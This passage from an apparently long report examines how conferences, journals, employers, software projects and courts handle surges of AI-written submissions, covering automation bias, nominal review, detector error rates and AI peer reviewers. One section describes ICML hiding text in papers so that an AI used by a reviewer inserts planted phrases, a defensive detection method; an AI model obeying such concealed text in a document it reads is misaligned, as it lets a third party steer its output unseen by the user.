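Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on how people review such suggestions. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves, but presented the figures as AI output. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no worse. Offering a bonus to the most accurate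 participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Whether participants caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on how much work it took to correct. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Fluent machine-written submissions probably contain few simple slips, which leaves reviewers with the harder errors.

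Experts doing their normal work may be less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Three of the nine also had this design, and they found much weaker bias than the other six. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists said that 6.5% of a medical AI's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. They caught most of these fabrications, and cardiologists working with the AI made fewer errors overall. Oversight can therefore work, but the patent evidence suggests it would work less well if the same experts had half the time.

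### Can reviewers recognise AI text?

An institution that wants only human work must also have its reviewers tell human work from AI work, which most people do badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. People did reliably better than guessing in only two of 24 results on text. Their average accuracy was 58% on documents that gatekeepers use to judge the author, such as personal statements, manuscripts and essays.

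If reviewers are equally accurate on both kinds of text and receive 100 AI texts and 100 human ones, 58% accuracy means that they catch 58 of the AI texts and wrongly flag 42 of the human ones. An editor could hardly ban people on that basis. In several of the studies, evaluators also thought the AI documents were better written.

Some readers are more accurate than the averages suggest. Two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised people's accuracy to only about 55%, and other research in which people who write with chatbots every day recognised AI non-fiction very well. Clarke, who has read thousands of suspicious stories, may well be one of these skilled readers. An institution with few of them has to give each one more to read.

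Human reviewers may also get tired. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that people judging news items improved over the first 15 to 20, then got worse after about 30 and increasingly called items fake. This finding needs confirming because only about 2% of the items were human-written, and the published totals come to about two judgments per person, although the paper gives a minimum of five.

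### Approval without review

Human review usually gives way gradually, and the institution's own figures may not show it. Suppose one item in ten contains a serious error and reviewers with enough time catch 80% of these errors. In 100 items, they catch eight errors and miss two. Now suppose the volume doubles, reviewing hours stay the same, and the reviewers catch only 40%. In 200 items, they catch eight errors and miss 12. The records show twice as many decisions and the same number of errors caught, which looks like better productivity because nobody has recorded the sixfold rise in missed errors.

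Some of those approvals are nominal review, in which the record shows that a person approved an item although nobody had the time or information to judge it. A filter can make this almost effortless by showing the reviewer a score and a recommended decision. The reviewer can agree with one click, but has to read the item and write down a reason to disagree. If the recommendations are usually right, a reviewer who always agrees will usually be right too, and will finish on time. The filter's recommendation then becomes the decision, though the reviewer remains responsible for the result.

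Nominal review can also begin before V × L exceeds C. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, for example, followed bad advice without facing a flood. An institution can test for nominal review by planting items with known errors in the queue, as Naito recommends, and counting how many its reviewers approve.

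## What have scientific journals and conferences done?

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers read it and advise the editors on whether to accept it. Most do this work, called peer review, unpaid and alongside their own research. Much AI research is published at a few large annual conferences.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its January 2026 conference, according to AAAI (2026). About 23,000 went to review, nearly twice as many as the year before. The conference nearly tripled its reviewing committee in a year, to over 28,000 people, whereas Naito assumes that review capacity grows slowly. It could hardly triple the committee again, because that would take about 84,000 reviewers and the submitted papers had only a little over 75,000 authors.

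*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the management journal Organization Science received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than in the equivalent period two years earlier. To cope, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

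### What the extra papers contain

The growth could come from fraud, from low-effort work or from honest researchers who now write faster. Gartenberg and colleagues scored every abstract with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Submissions with little or no AI text have fallen since the launch of ChatGPT, so papers with more of it account for the whole increase. Their success varied widely:

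| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers in the 15–30% band did about as well as those with almost no AI text, which is why much of that growth is probably honest work. Editors rejected most papers that scored above 30%. They probably didn't recognise the AI text, and apparently rejected the papers because the work was weak. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer significant, so weaker researchers may simply rely on AI more, rather than AI making their papers worse. Career incentives also seem to matter, because AI-heavy submissions rose most at business schools that had earlier responded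 strongly to a ranking based on publication counts.

Fraud is harder to count. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and rejected 779 of them, or 4%, for breaking its rules, according to ICLR (2026). Some of the rejected papers cited work that doesn't exist. The 4% doesn't measure deliberate deceit, because a fabricated reference may come from a careless author who trusted a chatbot, and because the figure leaves out invented data that nobody noticed. ICLR (2025) also reports possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, which is closer to what spammers do.

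Organization Science has delegated none of its decisions. It ran the detector only for the study, and its editors still judge every paper.

### Reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot

Reviewers can delegate their part of the decision to AI without telling anyone. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full, and that more than half of all the reviews contained some AI text. Pangram sells the detector used for this estimate and wants conferences to use it. But the detector classed none of ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated, so few of the 15,899 are likely to be misclassified human reviews.

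A typical paper had about four reviews. If the AI reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers received at least one, and about 3% received three or more.

Some of these reviewers may have formed their own opinions and had a chatbot write them up. Emi doubts this, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. If AI had only changed the wording, he argues, the scores should have been the same. But hurried reviewers might be both more lenient and more likely to use a chatbot. If Emi is right, a good deal of the reviewing at ICLR was nominal.

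In response, ICLR used automated filters to advise the people making decisions. It ran two AI detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told the area chairs, senior researchers who each oversee a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs took this into account when they judged a review's quality. Other software looked up the references in every submission. It made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated, so at least three people checked each paper with flagged references before the conference could reject it. Authors could also appeal.

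The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was stricter with reviewers who had promised not to use AI. Reviewers could choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the organisers marked each paper's file invisibly to human readers. If a reviewer gave the file to an AI, the resulting review would usually contain two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had accepted the ban. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who broke the ban, whatever the papers' merits.

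A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They could also show a reviewer the two phrases, a much clearer reason for the accusation than a detector's score. But the method catches only careless reviewers. The 795 reviews were about 1% of ICML's total, and the true number of violations may be much higher.

At Organization Science, more than 30% of recent reviews contain some AI text. These reviews focus more on theory and less on data than human ones, but Gartenberg and colleagues found little evidence that they changed editors' decisions. The researchers suspect that editors ignore these reviews and rely on their own judgment or the other reviews, which gives the editors more work.

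### An official AI reviewer

For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one review labelled as AI-generated. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built the system on OpenAI's GPT-5 and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering the problem and claimed contribution, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the mathematics and the significance of the results. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and revised it. It produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid.

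The organisers didn't let the system score papers or recommend accepting or rejecting them, and it didn't replace any human reviewers. At least two people also reviewed each paper in the first phase. Senior committee members then decided which papers went on to a second phase, which had more human reviews. They could use the AI review in that decision. Authors could reply to the AI review only if their paper passed the first phase.

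Nobody could read all 22,977 AI reviews before they went out, so a second model screened them for problems such as bias or revealing an author's name, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The team also checked the 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found only one error, which was a real paper listed with the wrong venue.

Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review they saw, human or AI. They rated statements such as "This review was a thorough review for this conference" on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The team received 5,834 responses and compared the averages on nine questions. AI reviews did better on six:

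| The review … | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| raised points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| suggested useful improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| suggested useful improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| was thorough | +0.48 |
| overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| contained technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
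| made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI judged novelty and importance badly. They also found its reviews too long, and it misread some equations and tables. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

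These averages probably overstate the preference for AI reviews. Authors preferred the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did, and they supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate human reviewers more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would lower the human average. Respondents also knew which reviews were AI-generated, and the 2,009 responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of those reviews. Authors and committee members still favoured the AI reviews when counted separately, so the mix of respondents doesn't fully explain the preference, but the size of the preference is uncertain.

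Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that an AI model had planted in published papers. GPT-5 found 43% of them with a single request, and the full system found 64%. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76%, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, at 45%, which fits the complaint about its judgment of importance. Nobody gave the same papers to human reviewers, so the test doesn't show whether people would have found more.

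In the questionnaires, 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Automation bias therefore doesn't seem to have been widespread, although people may not notice when advice sways them. AAAI also announced that AI would summarise reviewers' discussions for senior committee members. The questionnaires didn't cover these summaries, which can influence a decision by what they leave out.

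### Papers rejected on a detector's score

NeurIPS, another of the largest AI conferences, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. In 2026 the track required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs then ran Pangram on all 969 submissions. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of them (18.4%) and require authors to prove that another 123 (12.7%) followed the rule.

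Pangram divides a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability exceeds 75%, and the paper's score is the share of passages flagged. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that a few AI sentences could get a long passage flagged, so they switched to passages of about 100 words, which made the detector less likely to flag text. As a test, the chairs had ChatGPT write ten papers. All ten scored at least 90% with the long passages, but only seven did with the shorter ones.

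| Pangram score | Further condition | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers | 79 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance |

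To prove compliance, authors had to provide an online version history of the paper, including a draft from before they used AI. They also had to show that AI had added nothing of substance and that people had checked its edits. The deadline was 15 June. Honest authors who hadn't kept their drafts would have struggled to do this. The chairs deliberately put the burden of proof on authors because they thought the research community shouldn't have to sort out the borderline cases.

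The detector's decisions on those 123 papers could be appealed, but there was no usable appeal for the 77 with the highest scores. People had still written the rule and chosen the threshold. ICLR had about twenty times as many submissions and still required a person to find evidence before it rejected a paper, so volume doesn't explain why NeurIPS delegated more. The chairs said they did so because AI-written arguments push the work of checking onto reviewers, and because too many submissions seemed to break the rule for them to rely on authors' declarations.

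One rejected researcher objected that the detector was uncalibrated. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran it on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The researcher did not claim that AI had written these papers. All the scores were below the 80% threshold, but if they are comparable, 69% would have been enough to reject an author who had declared no AI use.

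Another objection is that nobody can tell authors what in their writing triggered the detector. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, described his detector as essentially a black box that can't explain a particular verdict in detail. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, wants publishers that use detectors to disclose their methods and always let authors defend themselves. NeurIPS published its method and thresholds in detail, but most authors whose papers it rejected outright had no regular way to reply.

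### How often the detectors are wrong

Leading detectors now very rarely mistake purely human writing for AI. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a test in which Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%), and the true rate is probably no higher than 0.11%. An independent audit of leading commercial detectors by Jabarian and Imas, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that Pangram had a false positive rate below 0.1% and missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI text, according to Gartenberg and colleagues. In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts.

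AI detectors miss much more when AI rewrites a person's text or imitates a person's style. In the October 2026 test, Pangram classed 26.5% of the AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% of those in the health sciences as fully human. The miss rate also depended strongly on which version of a model did the rewriting, so a detector's accuracy can change when a new model comes out. The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI text from a short prompt and AI text that imitated a particular author. All three were almost perfect on the AI text from a short prompt. They missed up to a fifth of the imitations, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing, according to The Decoder.

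A detector's false positive rate depends on which verdicts an institution treats as a violation. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives when only the "AI" label counted as AI use, but many more when "mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted lower-confidence verdicts.

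Light AI editing causes the most serious disagreement. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which were certainly written by people. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The paper counts these flags as mistakes, while the October test, which also had AI rework human abstracts, counted them as successes, and which is right depends on the venue's rules.

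Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, 15,000 written by people without AI and 5,000 reworked by AI. The detector flags 0.02% of the first group and 68.6% of the second, Pangram's rate for rewritten abstracts in the physical sciences.

| What the conference forbids | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reworking by AI | 3,430 | 3 | 1,570 |
| Only heavy reworking, which 1,000 of the 5,000 papers had | 686 | 2,747 | 314 |

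In the upper row, nearly every flag is right, and the main problem is that almost a third of violators go undetected. In the lower row, four in five flagged authors have done nothing wrong. The lower row is a pessimistic case, because a detector probably flags heavy reworking more often than light reworking, and a venue can raise its threshold as NeurIPS did. Still, an author who used AI to fix her grammar can learn very little about her own risk from a false positive rate of 0.02%.

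Mistakes on papers written entirely by humans can't explain the NeurIPS result. Even at the higher rate of 0.11%, 969 such papers would produce about one wrong flag, and the chairs acted against 301. The risk is to authors who used AI only as the rules allowed. The chairs tested permitted uses such as proofreading on ten passages each, and Pangram flagged none. But a detector that flags a quarter of such passages would still have about a one in eighteen chance of flagging none out of ten. The high rates for edited abstracts are concerning, although an abstract is much shorter than a paper, and NeurIPS usually acted only when Pangram flagged at least 80% of a paper's passages.

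Even a correct flag shows only that AI wrote the text. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, distinguishes people who also let AI do the thinking from those who used it only to write up their own ideas. If a conference considers it twice as bad to reject an acceptable paper as to admit an unacceptable one, it should reject on a flag alone only if more than two thirds of flagged authors let AI do the thinking. If 40% of all authors did so and another 20% used AI only to write up their own ideas, the share is exactly two thirds. If the second group is 25% of authors, the share falls to 62%, and the conference shouldn't reject on the flag alone. These percentages are guesses, as Jessica says, but nobody has better ones. Jessica still thinks the volume of questionable AI papers is currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging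 people from writing with AI.

### Can AI tell good research from bad?

If AI could judge merit, conferences could use it to reject weak papers, whoever wrote them. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter.

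If AI models ranked papers well, a conference could correct for their generous scores by accepting only the highest-scoring papers. Baig, Joren and Benton tested a similar ability in August 2026 with TASTE, a benchmark in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a measured 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%, so the newer models may not be worse. But they show no sign of the rapid progress AI has made in mathematics and programming.

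Models may do better at peer review than on TASTE, because a finished paper offers more to check than a proposal. Participants in the AAAI pilot valued the AI's error-finding but criticised its judgment of importance, which fits this pattern. Even if models improve, authors can tailor papers to suit an AI reviewer. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that existing tools are vulnerable.

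### Who should have the authority?

In the AAAI survey, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future peer review and 14.5% did not. Supporters valued an extra check unaffected by fatigue or rivalry. Some suggested that authors use AI reviews before submitting, which would improve papers without involving AI in the decision. Opponents feared that AI reviews would mislead the people who make the decisions and that researchers would gradually lose the skill of reviewing. Others objected on principle that peer review depends on trust and human effort.

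According to Emi, the economist Alex Imas, one of the two auditors of detectors, argues that conferences should automate reviewing entirely if AI is good enough to replace human judgment. If it isn't, he thinks they should punish fully AI-written reviews, because these are so easy to produce that they will soon crowd out human ones. He adds that judging the quality of an AI review takes as much work as reviewing the paper. That is true of a verdict on a paper's importance, but less so of a specific claim. A reader can check an alleged mistake in an equation, for example, in a few minutes.

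In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue for limiting the power of any single reviewer, human or AI. Of ten criteria that reviewers commonly use, they find that only one, whether a paper reports everything it should, can be checked fairly reliably at the time of the decision. A paper's future importance, for example, can't be known by then. An AI trained on old reviews therefore learns from unverified opinions, and better training for human reviewers has the same problem. They propose that a reviewer who criticises a paper should not be able to turn that criticism into a recommendation alone. Someone else would first check whether the evidence supports the criticism, authors could challenge it, and unsupported reviews that had affected a decision would stay on record.

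These safeguards would apply equally to a detector's score, and NeurIPS's rejections without appeal would not meet them. They would also take time. If a second person spent even half an hour checking each of ICLR's 76,139 reviews, the checks would take about 38,000 hours, or more than two hours per ICLR reviewer.

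## What have employers, software projects, courts and public agencies done?

Employers, software projects, courts and public agencies also take submissions from strangers. They differ in how easily they can check a submission and in whether the law requires them to consider it. An employer can hardly verify a cover letter but is free to ignore it. A programmer can test a bug report by trying to reproduce the bug. A judge has to rule on a motion even if a chatbot wrote it.

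### More applications than employers read

Recruiters process about 291 applications for each person they hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios (2026). LinkedIn received an average of 11,000 applications a minute in June 2025, up more than 45% in a year (Fortune, 2025). *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports that applications per recruiter have grown about fivefold on the hiring platform Greenhouse. AI explains some of this growth, but applications per hire also rise when firms hire fewer people, and applications per recruiter rise when firms cut their recruiting staff.

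In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, and the 2.7 million applications for them. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT came out and 63 afterwards, although employers posted almost as many jobs a month as before.

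Judging by their clicks and each application's place in the list, employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and about 17 afterwards. The number of applications roughly doubled, so the share that got any attention fell from about two fifths to just over a quarter. The website orders the list mainly by workers' reputation and past performance, and what they write doesn't affect the order. The ranking doesn't remove any applications, but when a job has 63 applicants, employers usually don't read the applications near the bottom.

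### What a cover letter used to show

Before chatbots, applicants had to put effort into tailoring a letter to each job post. Economists call such a letter a costly signal, after a 1973 theory by Michael Spence. It is useful to an employer if good workers find it easier or more worthwhile to write than weak workers do. It stops being useful when everyone can produce one without effort.

To test whether this had happened, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score letters out of 18 on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood how hard the task was. The five criteria about the job counted double, and a letter copied almost word for word from the applicant's earlier one got no points for them. The researchers then estimated how employers traded off better letters against lower prices.

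Before ChatGPT, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. From late March 2024, the same increase was equivalent to a price cut of only $14.85. Scores also varied more by then, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the value of each point had fallen by nearly two thirds.

Employers had good reason to discount the letters. In April 2023 the website gave paying members a tool that wrote a letter with one click. These letters scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. Among hired workers in the earlier period, each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In the later period the link was about zero. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 jobs, but its margin of error is about half a percentage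 point, which is too small to explain the fall. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers can't see how long a worker spent.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market from before ChatGPT with the letters removed. The ablest fifth of workers got hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed changes of this size, and the simulation removes a signal that employers still give some weight to. Wages in the simulation fell by 5%, which more than offset the weaker hires and left employers very slightly better off. If the real market works like this, employers have little financial reason to restore the signal.

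Employers could rely on workers' reputation scores instead of letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers 5.8 million applications made on the same website between January and September 2023, before and after the letter-writing tool appeared. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop came within a month and was larger among experienced employers. It also affected letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which those were. The correlation between workers' reputation scores and replies rose by 22%.

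This shift disadvantages newcomers, as sender reputation does in email. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, unlike the simulated 5% fall in pay, but their data end five months after the tool's launch. Both studies also cover a single website for small jobs. An employer filling a permanent post can interview applicants and call their former managers, so the loss of the cover letter as a signal may matter less there.

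Many employers have automated the interview too. About 63% of American applicants have been interviewed by an AI system, according to Axios, and 38% say they have abandoned an application because it included an AI interview.

### Who rejects the applicant?

The best evidence on how much employers delegate comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain. According to the *Introduction* to its report on automated recruitment, the ICO contacted 37 employers in 2025 that it thought likely to use automated recruitment tools. Most of them believed that people were making their decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably letting software decide alone. Because of how the ICO chose these employers, the proportion among all employers is probably lower.

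The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software gives every candidate a red, amber or green score. Managers are trained to review all the scores, but one manager reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicks the button. Review is therefore nominal for only some of the applicants. The manager uses the scores as advice about the highly rated candidates, while the scores in effect determine the outcome for the rest.

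Other employers let software reject applicants without requiring a person to click to confirm. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter looks at the application.

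Since 5 February 2026, British law has let employers leave most such decisions to software alone, provided that applicants can give their side, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result. Employers who think their managers are deciding have no reason to set up these safeguards for automated decisions, and the ICO found that such employers hadn't, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. All 16 have agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations.

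The employers said they used the tools for efficiency and faster hiring. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that they used them mostly for jobs that traditionally attract many applicants, and for graduates and apprentices, whose CVs tend to look alike. One company receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 such places. One recruiter spending five minutes on each application would need more than five months to read them all. Some employers had stopped using automated recruitment because they no longer needed it.

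Many employers begin automatic screening with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country, and anyone rejected for an answer can work out why. The reason is much harder to work out when the rejection is based on a personality score from a computer game. Only 21% of recruiters in a survey cited by Axios were very confident that their systems weren't removing qualified people.

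### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether the company that sells the software shares responsibility for such rejections. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. The court found that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it said Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

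In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. It reasoned that they were challenging one common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software penalises signs of illness or disability, such as career gaps. Workday replied that its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

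More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the nationwide classes that the plaintiffs want for their other claims. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

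That comparison helps Workday, because a rejection alone doesn't show that the software caused it. An applicant who wants to challenge an automated rejection first has to prove that the rejection was automated, and the proof is in the records of the employer and its supplier. Workday also argues, HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, which is the harm a neutral-looking practice does to one group. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

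### Bug reports that anyone can test

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations, by the estimate on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of its founder, Daniel Stenberg. The project used to pay a bounty to anyone who reported a security flaw in it. During 2025 it received more and more reports in which a chatbot had invented the flaw.

LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly worked a little better, but not well enough. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying bug bounties. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project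 said that the reward gave people too strong a temptation to invent flaws "in bad faith".

In terms of the sender's condition, curl cut the profit from a successful report and left the filtering to people. By April, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk was no longer a problem, even though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. Stenberg could tell that almost all of them involved AI, and most were very good. The project confirmed a vulnerability in 15% to 16% of them, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the junk arrived. Among the rest, more than before described real bugs that weren't security risks.

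Ending the bounty probably drove away people who had been submitting guesses for money, but it can't explain why reports improved at other projects too. When Stenberg asked around informally, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. Better AI models are the more likely cause of the good reports, and they may also have reduced the bad ones.

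The improvement made more work for curl, which was now receiving more than four times as many reports a year as it did before 2025. If 15% are right, getting 400 reports instead of 100 means 60 vulnerabilities to fix instead of 15, and 340 other reports to examine instead of 85. Naito predicts this effect because every item that passes needs a response, such as a software patch, however quickly AI can judge it. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record, and feared that projects without extra maintainers would fall behind. Attackers can use the same AI tools to find the flaws first.

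A maintainer can check whether a reported bug is real by following the report's steps and seeing whether the program misbehaves, whoever or whatever wrote the report. Judging whether an attacker could exploit the bug still takes an expert. Software can do some of the routine work. In 2025 HackerOne, the platform that handles curl's reports, began offering a service in which AI agents flag duplicates and likely threats before human analysts check them. A wrong verdict on a bug report is easier to correct than one in hiring, because the reporter can supply a better demonstration.

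### Filings that a judge has to read

Schneier and Sanders write on Schneier on Security that courts around the world are receiving a flood of AI-generated filings, especially from people who represent themselves, and that some courts use AI to sort and process them. They give no figures, so the size of the flood is much less certain for courts than for hiring or software.

Software can check whether a filing arrived on time, is signed and cites real cases, and can send it to the right department, all without deciding the dispute. The rules of the American federal courts forbid a clerk to refuse a document merely because its form is wrong. Only a judge can dismiss a frivolous case early, and the losing party can appeal. These rules limit how much courts can delegate, so the work still falls on judges and on the opponents who have to answer each filing.

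Much of the increase in court filings may come from people with honest claims. A tenant facing eviction might have a good defence that she could not have put into legal language without a chatbot. A filter that rejected AI-written filings would reject hers along with the frivolous ones, and if her deadline had passed, she could lose her home before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Patents, public comments and a false tip

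The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito, who cites the figure, says the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month is weak evidence, since a few companies filing in bulk could produce such a jump. The count also doesn't reflect how much work each application involves. Naito contrasts a ten-page application that has three claims with a 120-page application that has fifty.

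If the surge was real demand, the examination work will come later, because the Japanese office examines an application only after somebody requests it, which can be up to three years after filing. The office received about 52,000 more applications in December than in November. Examining all of the additional applications would take nearly a million hours if each took 19 hours, the average for American examiners in Frakes and Wasserman's study. Software can search earlier patents and suggest a category, but an examiner has to decide whether the invention is new and give reasons for any refusal.

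American agencies have more freedom to sort public comments. They must invite comments on most proposed rules and consider the relevant points, but they don't have to answer each comment separately or treat the comments as a vote. Agencies were getting floods of comments before chatbots existed. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million in 2017 about its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

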